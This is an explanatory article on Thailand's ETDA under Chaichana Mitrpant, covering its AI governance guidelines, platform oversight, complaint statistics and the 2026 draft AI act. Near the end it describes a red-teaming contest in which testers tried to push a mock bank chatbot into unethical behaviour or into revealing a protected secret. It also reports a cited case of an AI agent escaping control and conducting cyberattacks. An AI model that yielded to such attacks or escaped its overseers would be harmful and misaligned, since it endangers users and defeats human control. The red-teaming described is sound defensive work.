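# Chaichana Mitrpant and Thailand's ETDA on AI governance

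## Who is Chaichana Mitrpant, and what can his agency require?

Chaichana Mitrpant is a Thai engineer and public official who has led Thailand's Electronic Transactions Development Agency (ETDA) since July 2020. ETDA is a public body under the Ministry of Digital Economy and Society. It sets standards for electronic transactions, supervises online platforms, handles complaints about online trade and fraud, and advises Thai organisations on how to govern their use of AI. It also released the draft AI act that went out for public comment in July 2026.

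ETDA's powers differ greatly across these jobs. On AI, it has worked through soft law, meaning guidelines and standards that it asks organisations to follow but cannot force on them. A hospital does not break the law merely by ignoring ETDA's AI guideline. Over online platforms, ETDA has binding powers under a royal decree, a form of Thai secondary legislation, so a large marketplace that ignores it can break the law.

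### From incident response to the top of the agency

Chaichana holds three degrees in electrical engineering, from Rice University, the University of Michigan and Universität Duisburg-Essen, according to *Dr. Chaichana Mitrpant*, an RSA Conference speaker biography from his years as ETDA's deputy director. In that job he headed ThaiCERT, the national team that responds to computer security incidents, and ETDA's digital forensics work, which recovers evidence from computers and phones. He also supervised a policy research team and sat on sub-committees that helped write the rules for electronic transactions.

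He had joined the agency in 2011 as assistant to its chief executive, according to Bangkok Post's *New ETDA head outlines core tasks for ecosystem*, published when he took over. As deputy, his duties included setting up the ASEAN-Japan Cybersecurity Capacity Building Centre, a regional training centre, and representing ETDA at meetings of ASEAN and the International Telecommunication Union. His background is in security and standards, and he came to AI later, as another technology that people had to be able to trust.

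His four-year term began on July 17, 2020. His predecessor, Surangkana Wayuparb, had left in December 2019. The term was due to end in July 2024, but he still holds the post. Post Today's *ETDA เปิดสถิติปัญหาออนไลน์ พบ “เว็บผิดกฎหมาย” อันดับ 1* (2026) named him as ETDA's director on September 12, 2026, so he must have received a second term or an extension. A second term of the same length would end in mid-2028.

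### Where ETDA sits

ETDA answers to the digital ministry and serves as the secretariat of the Electronic Transactions Committee, for which it prepares strategy and infrastructure standards. Legislation that took effect in 2019 widened its duties, and its budget then rose from 411 million baht in fiscal 2020 to 750 million in fiscal 2021, according to Bangkok Post.

ETDA gets its AI policy from higher levels of government. The Thai cabinet approved a national AI ethics guideline in 2021. In 2022 the government set up a National AI Committee chaired by the prime minister, and the cabinet approved a National AI Strategy and Action Plan that runs until 2027. Also in 2022, ETDA opened its AI governance centre to lead the promotion of responsible AI use. This chronology appears in the OECD policy database's entry for ETDA's *AI Governance Guideline for Executives* (2025).

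Thailand's own contact point filed that entry, which gives more weight to its admission that few organisations had put the ethics guideline into practice, though it had been available since 2021. To remedy this, ETDA published the executives' guideline in 2023, a clearer and more practical text for the heads of organisations. It is also voluntary, and the database lists it as non-binding. Whether a second voluntary guideline was a sensible first step or a way of putting off a harder one depends on how much damage one thinks AI was doing in Thailand in 2023.

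ETDA was working on AI rules at the same time as another public body, the National Digital Economy and Society Commission. In April 2024 the commission's secretary-general, Putchapong Nodthaisong, said that one of its subcommittees would soon consider regulations to enforce against those who violate AI ethics. Bangkok Post's *Policymakers set to prepare more AI rules* reported his statement and Chaichana's account of a draft law that ETDA had prepared. In the same article, Pattaraphan Paiboon, a partner at the law firm Baker & McKenzie, noted that the national roadmap requires an AI law by 2027.

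### "Co-Creation Regulator"

In his first weeks as director, Chaichana told the Bangkok Post that ETDA would "serve as a friendly regulator that will support digital entrepreneurs" rather than concentrate on control. He pointed out that many of those entrepreneurs were new or had yet to settle.

The later name for this is "Co-Creation Regulator". GFTN's *Dr. Chaichana Mitrpant* (2025), a biography for a finance conference in Bangkok, describes it as a model he champions and lists collaboration between ETDA and the parties concerned as its first element. By August 2026 the name had become "Co-Creation Regulator & Facilitator". According to Spring News' *ETDA เปิดวิสัยทัศน์ปี 2570* (2026), the role includes building the mechanisms that make online transactions easier and more trustworthy, as well as issuing laws, standards and guidelines.

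ETDA connects digital ID to public and private services, supervises platforms, takes complaints, develops AI guidance and teaches people digital skills. Some of this work is enforcement, and some is closer to running a utility. There is a good case for combining these roles, because companies are more likely to follow rules they helped to shape, and a small agency learns from them what is technically possible. But an agency that needs the goodwill of the firms it supervises has a reason to go easy on them, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is being patient or weak.

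### The platform law

ETDA can do more than persuade under the royal decree on digital platform services (the DPS law), which it administers. Its work on platform services covers online marketplaces and ride-hailing apps. Marketplaces must comply with the decree, but companies can treat ETDA's AI guideline as advice.

ETDA keeps its friendly style here too. In September 2026 it published a guide under the DPS law on the "total take rate", the full share of a sale that a marketplace keeps, including all fees. Jaruphan (2026), in *จบปัญหาหมกเม็ด!*, wrote that the guide is meant to let sellers know the whole cost before they join a sales campaign or buy an add-on service. The guide is a manual, though the newspaper called it a new set of rules, and ETDA is encouraging marketplaces to disclose their fees rather than ordering them to.

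### Scams, deepfakes and the complaint figures

ETDA's platform work and AI work overlap on online fraud. Deepfakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, recordings or videos that pass for real, can make familiar scams more convincing. In April 2024, Chaichana told the Bangkok Post that consumers worried about scams and deepfakes, that startups preferred to regulate themselves in future, and that Thai regulators saw no urgent need to impose strong, comprehensive AI rules.

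He was reporting what three groups thought, and the remark does not amount to a policy on deepfakes. Still, the consumers' worry did not change the regulators' timetable. This is defensible, because fraud is already a crime whatever tool the fraudster uses, and a broad AI law would do little to deter criminals who ignore existing laws. But a law against fraudsters does not oblige the platform that carries the fake to check or label anything. A labelling duty for platforms came only with the draft act of July 2026, as the law firm note Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) sets out, and the draft is not legally binding.

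ETDA runs a complaints service, 1212 ETDA, and Chaichana presented its latest figures in September 2026. From January to August the service received 23,525 complaints, down 14 percent from 27,375 in the same months of 2025. Post Today listed the five largest categories.

| Complaints to 1212 ETDA, January–August 2026 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal websites | 8,309 | 35.32% |
| Online buying and selling | 7,548 | 32.09% |
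| Other problems and enquiries | 2,286 | 9.72% |
| Unfair business practices | 2,073 | 8.81% |
| Personal data protection | 1,677 | 7.13% |

AI is not among them. The article's account of the figures mentions it once, as a way sellers make pictures or supporting information look more credible than they should. That is plausible, but nobody has counted how often it happens, and a buyer who receives rotten fruit after seeing a photograph of fresh fruit usually can't tell how the seller made the photograph. Total complaints fell during a year in which AI tools spread and improved, which doesn't fit well with a simple account of an AI-driven surge. But complaints depend on who reports fraud and don't measure how much takes place, so these numbers can't show whether AI is driving it.

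Complaints about digital platform services rose by 43 percent over the same period, to 4,034. Of the 10,514 such complaints ETDA has recorded since it began counting them separately in 2023, 52 percent concerned personal data, 44 percent unfair business practices, and under 3 percent ride-hailing. The fastest-growing part of the caseload is therefore largely about how platforms treat their users, and much less about strangers who cheat those users.

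ETDA commented on the figures in an article where Chaichana is the named speaker. It said online risk was turning from a problem of individual cases into a systemic one involving personal data, terms of service, opaque fees and redress for users. ETDA also counted 23,227 of the 2026 complaints, nearly 99 percent, as dealt with, but that figure does not show how many people got their money back.

### Who should pay for a scam

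In a typical online scam, a platform shows the advertisement, a telecoms company carries the call or message, a bank moves the money, and the victim approves the transfer. Any of them could have stopped it, and each can blame the others. Banks can say that the customer gave the order and that the fraud began on social media. Platforms can reply that they never handled the money. If victims bear the loss, the companies best placed to prevent fraud have little reason to spend on prevention. But if companies always repay victims, some customers will take less care and honest customers will face more checks.

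In its public statements, the government has spread the burden across platforms, banks and the public. In August 2026 the digital minister, Chaichanok Chidchob (not to be confused with Chaichana), said that Meta and other companies had to be ready to give up part of their business model and deal with the problem sincerely. He thought TikTok responded quickly and Meta was doing more than before but could do better. In Post Today's *ไชยชนก เล็งใช้ยาแรงคุมแพลตฟอร์มดิจิทัล* (2026), he also accepted that government measures might hurt some innocent people and that banks might have to add steps that would annoy customers. He did not say who should repay victims.

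Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul put more emphasis on what users can do. Opening an anti-fraud forum the same month, he made online crime a national priority and promised tougher enforcement, but he also urged people to stop and think before they transfer money. He gave the example of a fraudster who imitated a family member's voice and failed because the target called the relative back. RYT9's *อนุทิน ดันปราบอาชญากรรมออนไลน์เป็น วาระแห่งชาติ* reported only that the voice was fake, so AI may or may not have made it. The advice is sound for that call, but it becomes less reassuring as fakes improve, because it relies on the victim's suspicion and a good fake is meant to prevent suspicion.

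In this argument, Chaichana has done more to describe the problem than to say how it should be resolved. In September, ETDA called redress a systemic problem, which suggests that individual caution will not be enough but leaves open who should pay for the redress.

### Platform oversight in 2027

ETDA has made the DPS law one of its four priorities for 2027, along with digital ID, AI governance and help for small businesses going digital. It announced the list in August 2026 and presented it at its anniversary event in early September, which Jaruphan (2026) covered in *“ETDA” เปิดแผนปี 70 ชูอนาคต Digital Trust ไทย*. ETDA aims to make platform companies more transparent, fair and responsible, and to focus supervision more closely on the public's concerns, above all online threats and complaints about the platforms. The plan, as Spring News described it, sets a direction but does not yet include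 specific measures.

Some of the practical work with other agencies had already begun. On May 8, 2026, the government announced a joint drive on products sold online by ETDA, the consumer protection board, the industrial standards institute, the police and the big platforms. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, the plans included stricter identity checks on sellers, closer monitoring of listings and more action against scams. The identity checks are probably the most useful of these against fraud, since a seller who takes the money and vanishes relies on anonymity.

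The law ETDA works under may also change. Chaichanok, the digital minister, said in August that his ministry was studying China's fairly strict approach to platforms, including a centre for platforms similar to the government's existing operations centre for online crime. He stressed that this was still a study. In December, Jaruphan (2026) reported in *"ดีอี"ย้ำก.ม.เศรษฐกิจแพลตฟอร์มต้องวางกติกาแข่งขันที่เป็นธรรม* that the ministry's plans for a platform economy law emphasised supervision in proportion to risk, a say for business, legal certainty and less overlap between regulators. The ministry would be both a fair rule-setter and a partner in innovation. This is very close to Chaichana's own idea of a regulator, and some way from the Chinese model.

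## What does ETDA's AI governance centre ask organisations to do?

Chaichana also wants AI rules to fit the people who have to follow them. In his keynote at ETDA's AI Governance Week in Bangkok on June 29, 2026, he compared AI governance to Thai massage, which has to suit the person receiving it. He argued that no single framework will work for all industries and countries because they face different risks. GovInsider's *Thailand readies mandatory AI rules for public agencies* reported that he thought Thailand had made good progress on principles and now had to help organisations put them into practice.

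The comparison is reasonable, since a bank that uses AI to approve loans has to worry about biased refusals that nobody can trace afterwards, while a hospital has to worry about wrong diagnoses. But if each organisation decides what good governance means in its own case, outsiders will struggle to tell a rule that suits the organisation from one that is merely weak. How serious this problem is depends largely on how specific ETDA's requests are.

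### From clinic to practice centre

ETDA opened its centre in 2022 as the AI Governance Clinic and later renamed it the AI Governance Center (AIGC). It writes guidance, advises organisations, trains staff and shares research. It has an advisory panel made up mostly of foreign academics, and a group of Thai fellows that includes lawyers, doctors and engineers. According to Post Today's *เจาะลึกทิศทางไทย ขับเคลื่อน AI อย่างปลอดภัยและมีความรับผิดชอบ* (2026), the centre works on three main risks: malicious use, technical error, and users who don't understand the tools they use.

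ETDA is turning the AIGC into the AI Governance Practice Center (AIGPC), a change it has announced more than once. In June 2025 it publicised an "official launch" in *Prime Minister Paetongtarn Positions Thailand as Regional AI Ethics Leader*, which described the centre's training and certification as future work. That December, ETDA was still preparing to set up the AIGPC. On June 22, 2026, it announced that the AIGC was "set to become" the AIGPC and that it was restructuring the centre's mission and operations, according to Thailand4's *ETDA Launches AI Governance Week 2026 From Policy to Practice* (2026).

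Chaichana announced the transition again in his keynote a week later. In *Governance Meets Reality* (2026), Anont Tanaset, a specialist at Thailand's research and innovation policy office, dates the formal change to the same week, but ETDA's press release on the last day of the event still used the old name. By November, Post Today's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026) was describing the AIGPC as an established body.

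ETDA most likely launched a plan in 2025 and reorganised an existing centre in 2026. Post Today listed four jobs for the AIGPC: producing guidelines and tools, tracking risks and laws, training people, and advising organisations. The AIGC already did most of this. The new centre emphasises pilots and testing more, and ETDA hopes it will gain UNESCO status by early 2028.

### The executives' guideline

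The English version of the 2023 guideline, ETDA's *Thailand’s AI Governance Guideline for Executive*, has three pillars: governance structure, AI strategy and AI operation.

For governance structure, ETDA wants each organisation to have an AI governance council, led by a senior executive who can make decisions and commit resources. Legal, compliance, business and technical teams should be represented, and outside experts or regulators can join if necessary. The council sets policy, monitors whether AI systems are meeting their goals within acceptable risk, and evaluates whether the arrangement works. An organisation that already has an ethics board or a compliance team can assign the council's role to it. Staff also need training suited to their roles, such as AI project management for business teams and machine learning for engineers.

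Under the strategy pillar, ETDA asks managers to look for places where AI could add value, rank the possible uses by importance and readiness, plan the data they will need, and build a prototype. They then assess the risks, including cyberattacks, poor data, unfair treatment and loss of privacy. For the method, ETDA refers them to the international standard ISO/IEC 23894 and the risk framework of the US standards agency NIST.

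They also have to decide how much control people will keep over the system. ETDA distinguishes three levels.

| Level | Who decides | ETDA's example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | People make every decision, and AI only advises | AI that helps doctors diagnose disease |
| Human-over-the-loop | AI acts by itself, but people can step in or stop it | Cameras that check product quality |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | AI acts by itself, and people cannot step in | Chatbots and product recommendations |

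The choice may depend on how great the risk is, how severe the harm could be, whether it could be put right, and whether a person could realistically intervene. These four factors are more useful than the examples, because systems that use the same kind of technology can need very different levels of human oversight. A chatbot that gives a shop's opening hours can do little harm, but one that tells a borrower to skip a payment can do a lot.

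Under AI operation, the council oversees a system from design and data preparation through deployment and monitoring to retirement. The organisation should also tell users when they are dealing with AI, explain what the system can and cannot do, and give them somewhere to report mistakes. If it lets users switch the AI off, it should show them how.

### The generative AI guideline

The executives' guideline covers all kinds of AI. In October 2024, Sak Segkhoonthod (ETDA's senior adviser), Rojana Lamlert (the centre's head) and four colleagues extended it with guidance on systems that produce text, images, audio or video. Their *Generative AI Governance Guideline for Organizations* (2024) has five parts.

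It opens with definitions. Older AI systems mostly predict, decide or recommend, for instance by forecasting sales or spotting lung disease on an X-ray. A generative system produces new content that resembles its training data, and it chooses its output by probability. This explains many of the weaknesses discussed in the second part, after the benefits.

They list eight limitations and illustrate each with a short case. One user gets persuasive advice to buy shares in a company that doesn't exist. A teacher marks essays with AI and can't explain the scores. People applying for the same job receive different descriptions of it. In the most serious case, the system suggests an antacid to a patient who asks about stomach pain, but the problem is in the pancreas and the medicine could make it worse.

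The third part covers 12 categories of risk taken from NIST's work on generative AI, including help with chemical or nuclear weapons, false but convincing answers, leaked personal data, copyright infringement and sexually abusive content. Organisations are meant to judge how likely each risk is and how much damage it would do. This part also suggests nine kinds of safeguard, including human oversight, better control of data, checks on outside suppliers and cybersecurity.

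Two worked examples show how to match safeguards to risks. In one, a company's human resources chatbot invents staff benefits and gives one employee's personal data to another. The recommended safeguards are a button for reporting bad answers and tighter control over the data the chatbot can reach. In the other, a bank uses AI to write credit card advertisements, which may misstate the benefits or copy protected material. The recommended safeguard is for marketing staff to check each advertisement before a customer sees it.

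The fourth part groups organisations by how they obtain their AI. An "adopter" uses a finished product. A "customizer" connects an existing model to its own documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, or trains the model further on its own data. A "maker" builds a model from scratch. Most Thai organisations will presumably be adopters or customizers, so they will depend heavily on choices a supplier has already made.

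The last part goes back to the three pillars and adds duties specific to generative AI. Users should check output before they rely on it and report errors to their managers. Organisations should test their systems before and during use and build in protections against mistakes. All of this is voluntary, like the executives' guideline.

ETDA's advice has aged in one important respect. ETDA wrote it for systems that answer a prompt with content, which a person can read before using. AI agents now carry out long tasks on their own, and checking the result is too late if the agent has already made a payment or deleted a file. The advice on levels of human control still applies to agents, but organisations will need more detail on permissions and on how to stop a system partway through a task.

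### A hospital chatbot under both guidelines

Suppose a Thai hospital wants a chatbot to answer patients' questions. Its director sets up a council with a doctor, a lawyer, a nurse manager and the head of IT. They decide that the aim is to shorten telephone queues, and they list the questions patients ask most often.

Some of these questions are about parking or visiting hours, and others are about symptoms. ETDA's examples conflict on symptoms, because they put chatbots at the level with no human control and medical diagnosis at the level with the most. The four factors resolve the conflict. Bad advice about chest pain could kill someone, which can't be undone, so the council should send questions about symptoms to a nurse and let the chatbot answer the ones about parking and visiting hours.

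Under the generative AI guideline, the hospital is a customizer, since it will connect an existing model to its own leaflets and timetables. Its main risks are invented answers and leaked records. It can deal with leaks simply by not giving the chatbot access to patient files. To deal with invented answers, it needs to test the chatbot before launch, give patients a way to report errors, and name a person to read the reports. It must also tell patients that they are talking to a machine.

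This is sound advice, and a hospital that followed it would probably avoid the worst mistakes. But the guidelines leave the hospital to set its own thresholds, such as the error rate at which the council should refuse to launch, and nobody outside the hospital has to agree with the council's decision. A careless council could therefore still report that it had followed every step.

### Checking the systems themselves

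ETDA has been adding tools that should make such decisions less dependent on goodwill. Organisations can use the AI Readiness Scan to assess how prepared they are to use AI, and other tools to describe a planned use and assess its risks. ETDA also plans a governance sandbox, according to Post Today.

At AI Governance Week the centre released an impact assessment playbook with 12 toolkits, as Tanaset reported. It adapts a UNESCO method. Organisations using it define the purpose of a system, identify the people it could affect, assess the risks, choose safeguards, name who is responsible, and keep monitoring after launch. The playbook's most useful addition may be its attention to people outside the organisation, such as patients, whom a council of executives, lawyers and engineers can easily forget.

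On July 3, the last day of the event, ETDA turned to red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Its partners were the national electronics and computing research centre (NECTEC), the banking sector's cybersecurity team and the national cybersecurity agency. Chaichana argued that governance required ways to test whether a system was safe, fair and reliable, as well as policies and documents, according to RYT9's *ETDA ส่งท้าย AIGW 2026 เปิดเวที "AI Red Teaming" ครั้งแรกของไทย*.

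The contest had two tracks. In one, competitors talked to a mock bank's chatbot as ordinary customers might and tried to make it behave unethically. In the other, they looked for technical weaknesses that would make an AI system reveal a secret it was supposed to protect. Tanaset described the exercise as testing the banking sector against attacks, which slightly overstates it because the bank was not real. People could learn from the contest how to look for faults, but not whether any Thai bank's own chatbot was safe. Still, it is the part of ETDA's programme that comes closest to producing evidence about how an AI system behaves.

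ETDA also needs far more people who can use this material. GovInsider reported that it plans to go from a first group of 40 trainers to 3,000 trained executives by 2027. That is 75 executives for each original trainer, which is feasible if the course is short. But a short course may not be enough for someone who will chair a governance council.

### The school case

In his keynote, Chaichana also described a student who used generative AI to alter a classmate's image and then shared the result. He saw the case as evidence that AI governance had become part of daily life.

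ETDA responded with a pilot programme for schools. It trained 100 secondary school teachers in AI ethics and simplified its generative AI guidelines for classroom use. It also adapted UNESCO's impact assessment into an AI playbook for schools, and brought teachers, parents and students together to identify the risks of adopting AI.

In July 2026 ETDA began work on a governance framework for the whole education sector. Its partners include the Office of the Basic Education Commission, UNICEF Thailand and experts from Silpakorn University. More than 100 people, including school heads, teachers and parents, attended a meeting to discuss it. In Bangkokbiznews' *ETDA ผนึก 4 พันธมิตร* (2026), Chaichana said AI could support personalised learning and help teachers work more efficiently. He also wanted safeguards for personal data, fair access and children's rights, especially for vulnerable groups.

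The response doesn't match the incident very well. A playbook for adopting AI helps a school choose a tutoring program, but a student can make a fake picture with an app the school never chose. When that happens, the school needs to know how to support the victim, get the picture taken down and deal with the student who made it. Trained teachers may well handle such a case better, and students who understand the harm may be less likely to cause it. But the programme as described is mainly about responsible use in lessons, and 100 teachers is a very small start for a national school system.

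### A mandatory framework for state agencies

ETDA has proposed requiring public agencies to follow the executives' guideline, while it relies on persuasion with other organisations. Chaichana said that, once approved, the guideline would become "a mandatory framework for all state agencies using AI". GovInsider, which took the remark from the Bangkok Post, reported that ETDA hoped to start enforcing the guideline in the coming months.

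Reports differ on how far the proposal has got. Tanaset wrote that a national committee chaired by the digital minister had approved the guideline on June 29. Thairath Online's *DE Board Approves Stronger AI Governance* (2026) suggests the same in its title, but the article reports that the committee agreed only to send the guideline to the National Digital Economy and Society Board for endorsement, and then to the cabinet for approval. There was no public sign of a decision by either body in early December, so the guideline appears to remain voluntary, even for ministries.

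The government is a sensible place to start, because it can instruct its own agencies without waiting for parliament, and citizens often have no alternative when a public office treats them badly. But ETDA wrote the guideline as advice, with many examples and options, and let each organisation decide who sits on its council. That flexibility is a strength in a voluntary text, but under a mandatory one an agency could comply by setting up a council that meets twice a year and changes nothing. To make the duty effective, the cabinet would need to add a deadline, a minimum standard and someone to check compliance.

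### Does voluntary guidance change anything?

One objection is that voluntary guidance mostly reaches organisations that were already careful. Thailand's experience gives this some support. The cabinet approved the national AI ethics guideline in 2021, but in his June 2026 keynote Chaichana still described the move from principles to practice as the next step. Sak, who helped write ETDA's guidance, said in June 2025 that Thailand had so far relied on soft law and needed an AI law, as Leesa-nguansuk (2025) reported in *An intelligent approach to AI governance*.

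The centre has advised and trained staff at Thai Life Insurance, run a course for trainers at the industrial group SCG, and taught at Chulalongkorn University's medical faculty. AI Governance Week drew more than 1,000 people in person and over 24,000 online, with 51 sessions and 77 speakers, according to RYT9's *ถอดบทเรียน "AIGW 2026"* (2026). These figures measure interest, but they can't show whether anyone went on to set up a council or withdraw a chatbot that failed its tests. The named clients are large institutions that probably already have lawyers and compliance staff. A small shop that adds a chatbot to its website is much less likely to ask ETDA for help.

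Post Today reported in November that 88 percent of organisations worldwide were adopting AI, but only 8 percent of those had a full governance framework. Thailand's figures may be better or worse, but if its gap between adoption and governance is similarly wide, training a few thousand executives won't close it soon.

ETDA replies that a law would not be enough either. In its account of AI Governance Week, it argued that rules cannot work if regulators, executives, developers and users lack the understanding or tools to apply them. It also warned that a law suited to today's risks may not keep up with new ones. Leesa-nguansuk described ETDA's plan for sector regulators to oversee their own fields while organisations use its practical tools. ETDA intended to release up to 50 guidelines, tools or checklists. Some regulators have already acted. Thailand's securities regulator, the SEC, revised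 its guidance for the capital market in August 2026 in its *Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework and Handbook* (2026).

ETDA is right that a law needs competent people to make it work, and a hospital that already knows which AI systems it runs will find any future law much easier to obey. This supports having guidance as well as a law, but it gives no reason to think that guidance works by itself. Fifty documents could also be too many to be useful, since the organisations that most need help are the least likely to read them all.

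The Thailand AI Readiness Index, which Tanaset's office and two partners launched on July 2, may provide better evidence. They aim to assess 5,000 organisations in its first year. That would give a much broader picture than attendance figures, although an organisation can score well on readiness and still release a bad chatbot. ETDA could learn more, at low cost, by asking organisations a year after their training which AI projects they had changed or stopped because of it.

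## Does Thailand need a binding AI law, and what would ETDA's draft do?

In early December 2026 Thailand still had no general AI law. Officials have been drafting one since 2022, and ETDA released their fourth draft for comment in July 2026. It combines some control of AI businesses, the aim of the first draft, with some help for them, the aim of the second. It also adds a much stricter liability rule than ETDA had proposed a year earlier.

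### Two drafts with different aims

The Office of the National Digital Economy and Society Commission wrote the more restrictive text, a draft royal decree on AI service businesses. It would have classed some of these businesses as high-risk or prohibited. It would also have required certain providers, including foreign ones, to register with a regulator, and given people the right to know when they were dealing with a machine.

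ETDA's own bill, the AI Promotion Act, went to a public hearing in early 2023. Its main feature was a sandbox, in which ETDA could waive certain laws so that a company could test an AI system. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2023), which compared the two drafts, also described provisions on the exchange or sale of data and on fair contracts between AI companies and their users. ETDA wanted to certify AI products too, with a logo that buyers could recognise.

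Each draft dealt with a real problem. A start-up may need a traffic rule waived for its delivery robot, and a person denied a loan because of faulty software needs someone to make the lender fix the mistake. But a company would have had to register under one law and apply for waivers under the other. ETDA later decided to merge the two drafts.

### Chaichana's position in 2024

In April 2024 Chaichana told the Bangkok Post that ETDA and Thammasat University had spent almost two years studying AI rules in Europe and Brazil. The newspaper paraphrased him as saying that Europe and Brazil had both prohibited high-risk AI while using sandboxes and incentives to speed up development. The claim about prohibition is wrong, because the EU's AI Act bans a short list of practices and regulates high-risk systems, and Brazil had not yet passed an AI law.

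Chaichana thought Thailand could learn from what happened when larger countries enforced their rules. In the same interview, he said Thai regulators saw no urgent need for strong, comprehensive rules. But he did not argue against having a law, and ETDA had its own bill at the time. He seems to have wanted to help the industry first and decide on restrictions later.

Others also favoured patience. Dhiraphol Suwanprateep of Baker & McKenzie told the newspaper that Thailand should mainly promote AI and, if it had to regulate, start with generative AI, as China had. *ASEAN AI Governance Roundtable #1*, Orlowski's write-up of a Bangkok meeting for the research programme AI Singapore, reports that participants feared Thailand would copy the EU's AI act, as it had largely copied the EU's data protection law. One participant complained that Thailand was behaving as if it were already rich.

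They also worried about enforcement, which seems to me the stronger objection. If a government passes a demanding law but doesn't enforce it, only careful companies pay to comply.

### The turn towards a law in 2025

ETDA presented new draft principles on May 2, 2025. It said the earlier drafts had followed the EU's framework and needed revising to suit Thailand, according to Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Resumes Development of AI Regulatory Framework* (2025).

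Sak Segkhoonthod argued publicly for a law that summer. ETDA wanted one partly to remove legal barriers. Transport rules, for instance, did not provide for self-driving vehicles, according to The Thaiger's *Thailand plans AI legislation to boost adoption and governance*. This is a good reason for legislation even if one thinks AI is fairly safe, since a voluntary guideline cannot permit what existing law forbids. The digital ministry's permanent secretary, Wisit Wisitsora-at, backed the principles and said he wanted to draw Thais into AI rather than put up a barrier, The Phuket News reported in *New AI law wins government support* (2025).

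Under the principles, AI remains a human tool, and with one exception, a company cannot escape responsibility merely because its system did something unpredictable. If a shop's AI agent sells a 10,000-baht phone for 10 baht because of an error the shop could not reasonably have foreseen, a buyer who knew or could have known of the mistake cannot hold the shop to the sale.

ETDA heard from 80 organisations, including Google and Microsoft, and planned to go to the cabinet by the end of July 2025. Instead, it published a full draft for a second consultation almost a year later. Thailand changed prime ministers in between, which may explain part of the delay.

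ETDA's position had clearly moved by then, and Sak had argued for the law in 2025. Chaichana's own position is harder to establish. In his keynote of June 2026, days before the draft came out, he warned against a single framework for every industry. He wanted ETDA's guideline for executives to bind state agencies, but that is a much smaller step than binding private companies. As director he is responsible for the draft, so he presumably supports it. He may not think he has changed his mind, because in 2024 he wanted to watch other countries first, and he has since had two years to do so.

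### What is in the 2026 draft

Sources differ by a week on when the draft was released. Tilleke & Gibbins dated the release to July 2, and Tun-atiruj (2026), in *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach*, described a copy that the news service MLex had obtained by July 7. Baker McKenzie (2026) gave July 9, the day the consultation opened according to Digital Policy Alert's *Thailand* (2026). Most likely the text was circulating from July 2 and the formal consultation ran from July 9 to August 14.

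Under the draft's risk-based approach, duties increase with the harm a system could cause. The draft bans AI that manipulates people through subliminal techniques and AI that discriminates unfairly on a broad scale because it processes irrelevant data. A national AI committee could extend the ban to other serious risks.

High-risk systems are those that a royal decree designates because they affect national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities. This list, as Tilleke & Gibbins gives it, omits lending and hiring, two of the best-known areas where a biased system can hurt people. The ban on broad discrimination might cover the worst cases, and a financial regulator could write its own rules for lenders. A second decree could require companies to notify a regulator, register or obtain a licence before they deploy certain systems, which would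 bring back part of the 2022 decree.

Providers of high-risk AI would have to make it fit for purpose, transparent, fair and subject to meaningful human control. The regulator could issue guidelines in 13 areas, from cybersecurity to complaint handling. Deployers, the organisations that use such a system, would have to manage its risks, follow the provider's instructions, assign capable people to oversee it and report unforeseen risks. They would also have to keep its operating logs for at least six months. That may be too short in medicine, because a patient might learn only a year later that an AI system missed a tumour, and the hospital could have deleted the log by then.

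The committee could also prescribe contract terms for companies that supply AI to the government or to critical infrastructure, including what happens to the data when the contract ends. It could require companies to process data inside Thailand for AI services of national importance. This would make sensitive records easier for Thai courts to reach. But many of the best models run in foreign data centres, so a Thai agency might have to use a weaker model or wait for its supplier to build a data centre in Thailand.

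The parts of ETDA's draft that promote AI keep much of its 2023 bill. They include a sandbox, data sharing through Thailand's Big Data Institute, and a scheme that could improve companies' chances of getting government investment incentives if they follow good practice.

The draft exempts purely personal use, university research with ethics approval, and research and development before a product's release. The last exemption may be too broad now that developers test AI agents that can act on other people's computers. Post Today cited an OpenAI agent that escaped control and carried out cyberattacks as a reason AI governance matters more. If an agent escaped during testing and damaged a Thai company's systems, its developer could argue that the act did not apply.

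### A foreign image generator with Thai users

Suppose a Canadian company with no office in Thailand sells subscriptions to an image generator. A Thai customer uses it to make a picture of a famous doctor holding a bottle of diabetes pills, and posts the picture on social media as an advertisement. A man who trusts the doctor stops taking his prescribed medicine, buys the pills and ends up in hospital.

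The draft would cover the company because its product affects people in Thailand. The company would have to appoint a local coordinator or representative. For some types of system, the appointee would need full power to act for the company, with no limit on liability. The company would also have to assess the generator's risks, take steps to reduce them, and put a machine-readable mark in each picture. The heavier duties for high-risk AI would apply only if a royal decree designated the generator, which seems unlikely.

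The customer would have to disclose that AI made the picture, because it impersonates someone and concerns the properties of a drug. A fraudster won't do this, and a screenshot may remove the mark, so much depends on the social media platform, which would have to check for AI content, label it and let users report it.

The man in hospital could then seek damages under a rule of strict and joint liability, so he would not have to prove that anyone had been careless. Tilleke & Gibbins lists only three defences: force majeure (an event beyond anyone's control), the victim's own act or omission, and compliance with an official order. The company could argue that the man chose to stop his medicine. It apparently could not defend itself by showing that it had marked the picture and taken every sensible precaution. It is much less clear whether a court would treat the generator as a cause of the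 harm, given that a customer committed the fraud.

If the company's safeguards were inadequate, the regulator could order it to improve them. With a minister's approval, the regulator could ask a court to suspend the service temporarily. If the company still did not comply, the regulator could ask the court to make Thai internet providers block the service. Administrative fines run from 1 million to 5 million baht, very roughly 30,000 to 150,000 US dollars. A large foreign company could treat such a fine as a business expense, so the threat of blocking matters more to it. For a small Thai developer, a 5 million baht fine could be ruinous.

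### Who would be in charge

The 2026 draft differs from the 2025 principles in several ways that matter to a company in this position.

| | Draft principles, 2025 | Draft act, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides what is high-risk | Sector regulators or the central agency | The government, by royal decree |
| Central body | ETDA's AI governance centre (AIGC) | A national AI committee |
| Liability for harm | Depends on a duty of care | Strict, with three defences |
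| Suspending a service | Regulators issue an order | A regulator asks a court, with a minister's approval |

In 2025 ETDA wanted the AIGC to oversee the law, with one committee to set policy and another to monitor risks. Sector regulators would have handled their own industries, and the central agency would have coordinated them and covered whatever fell outside their fields.

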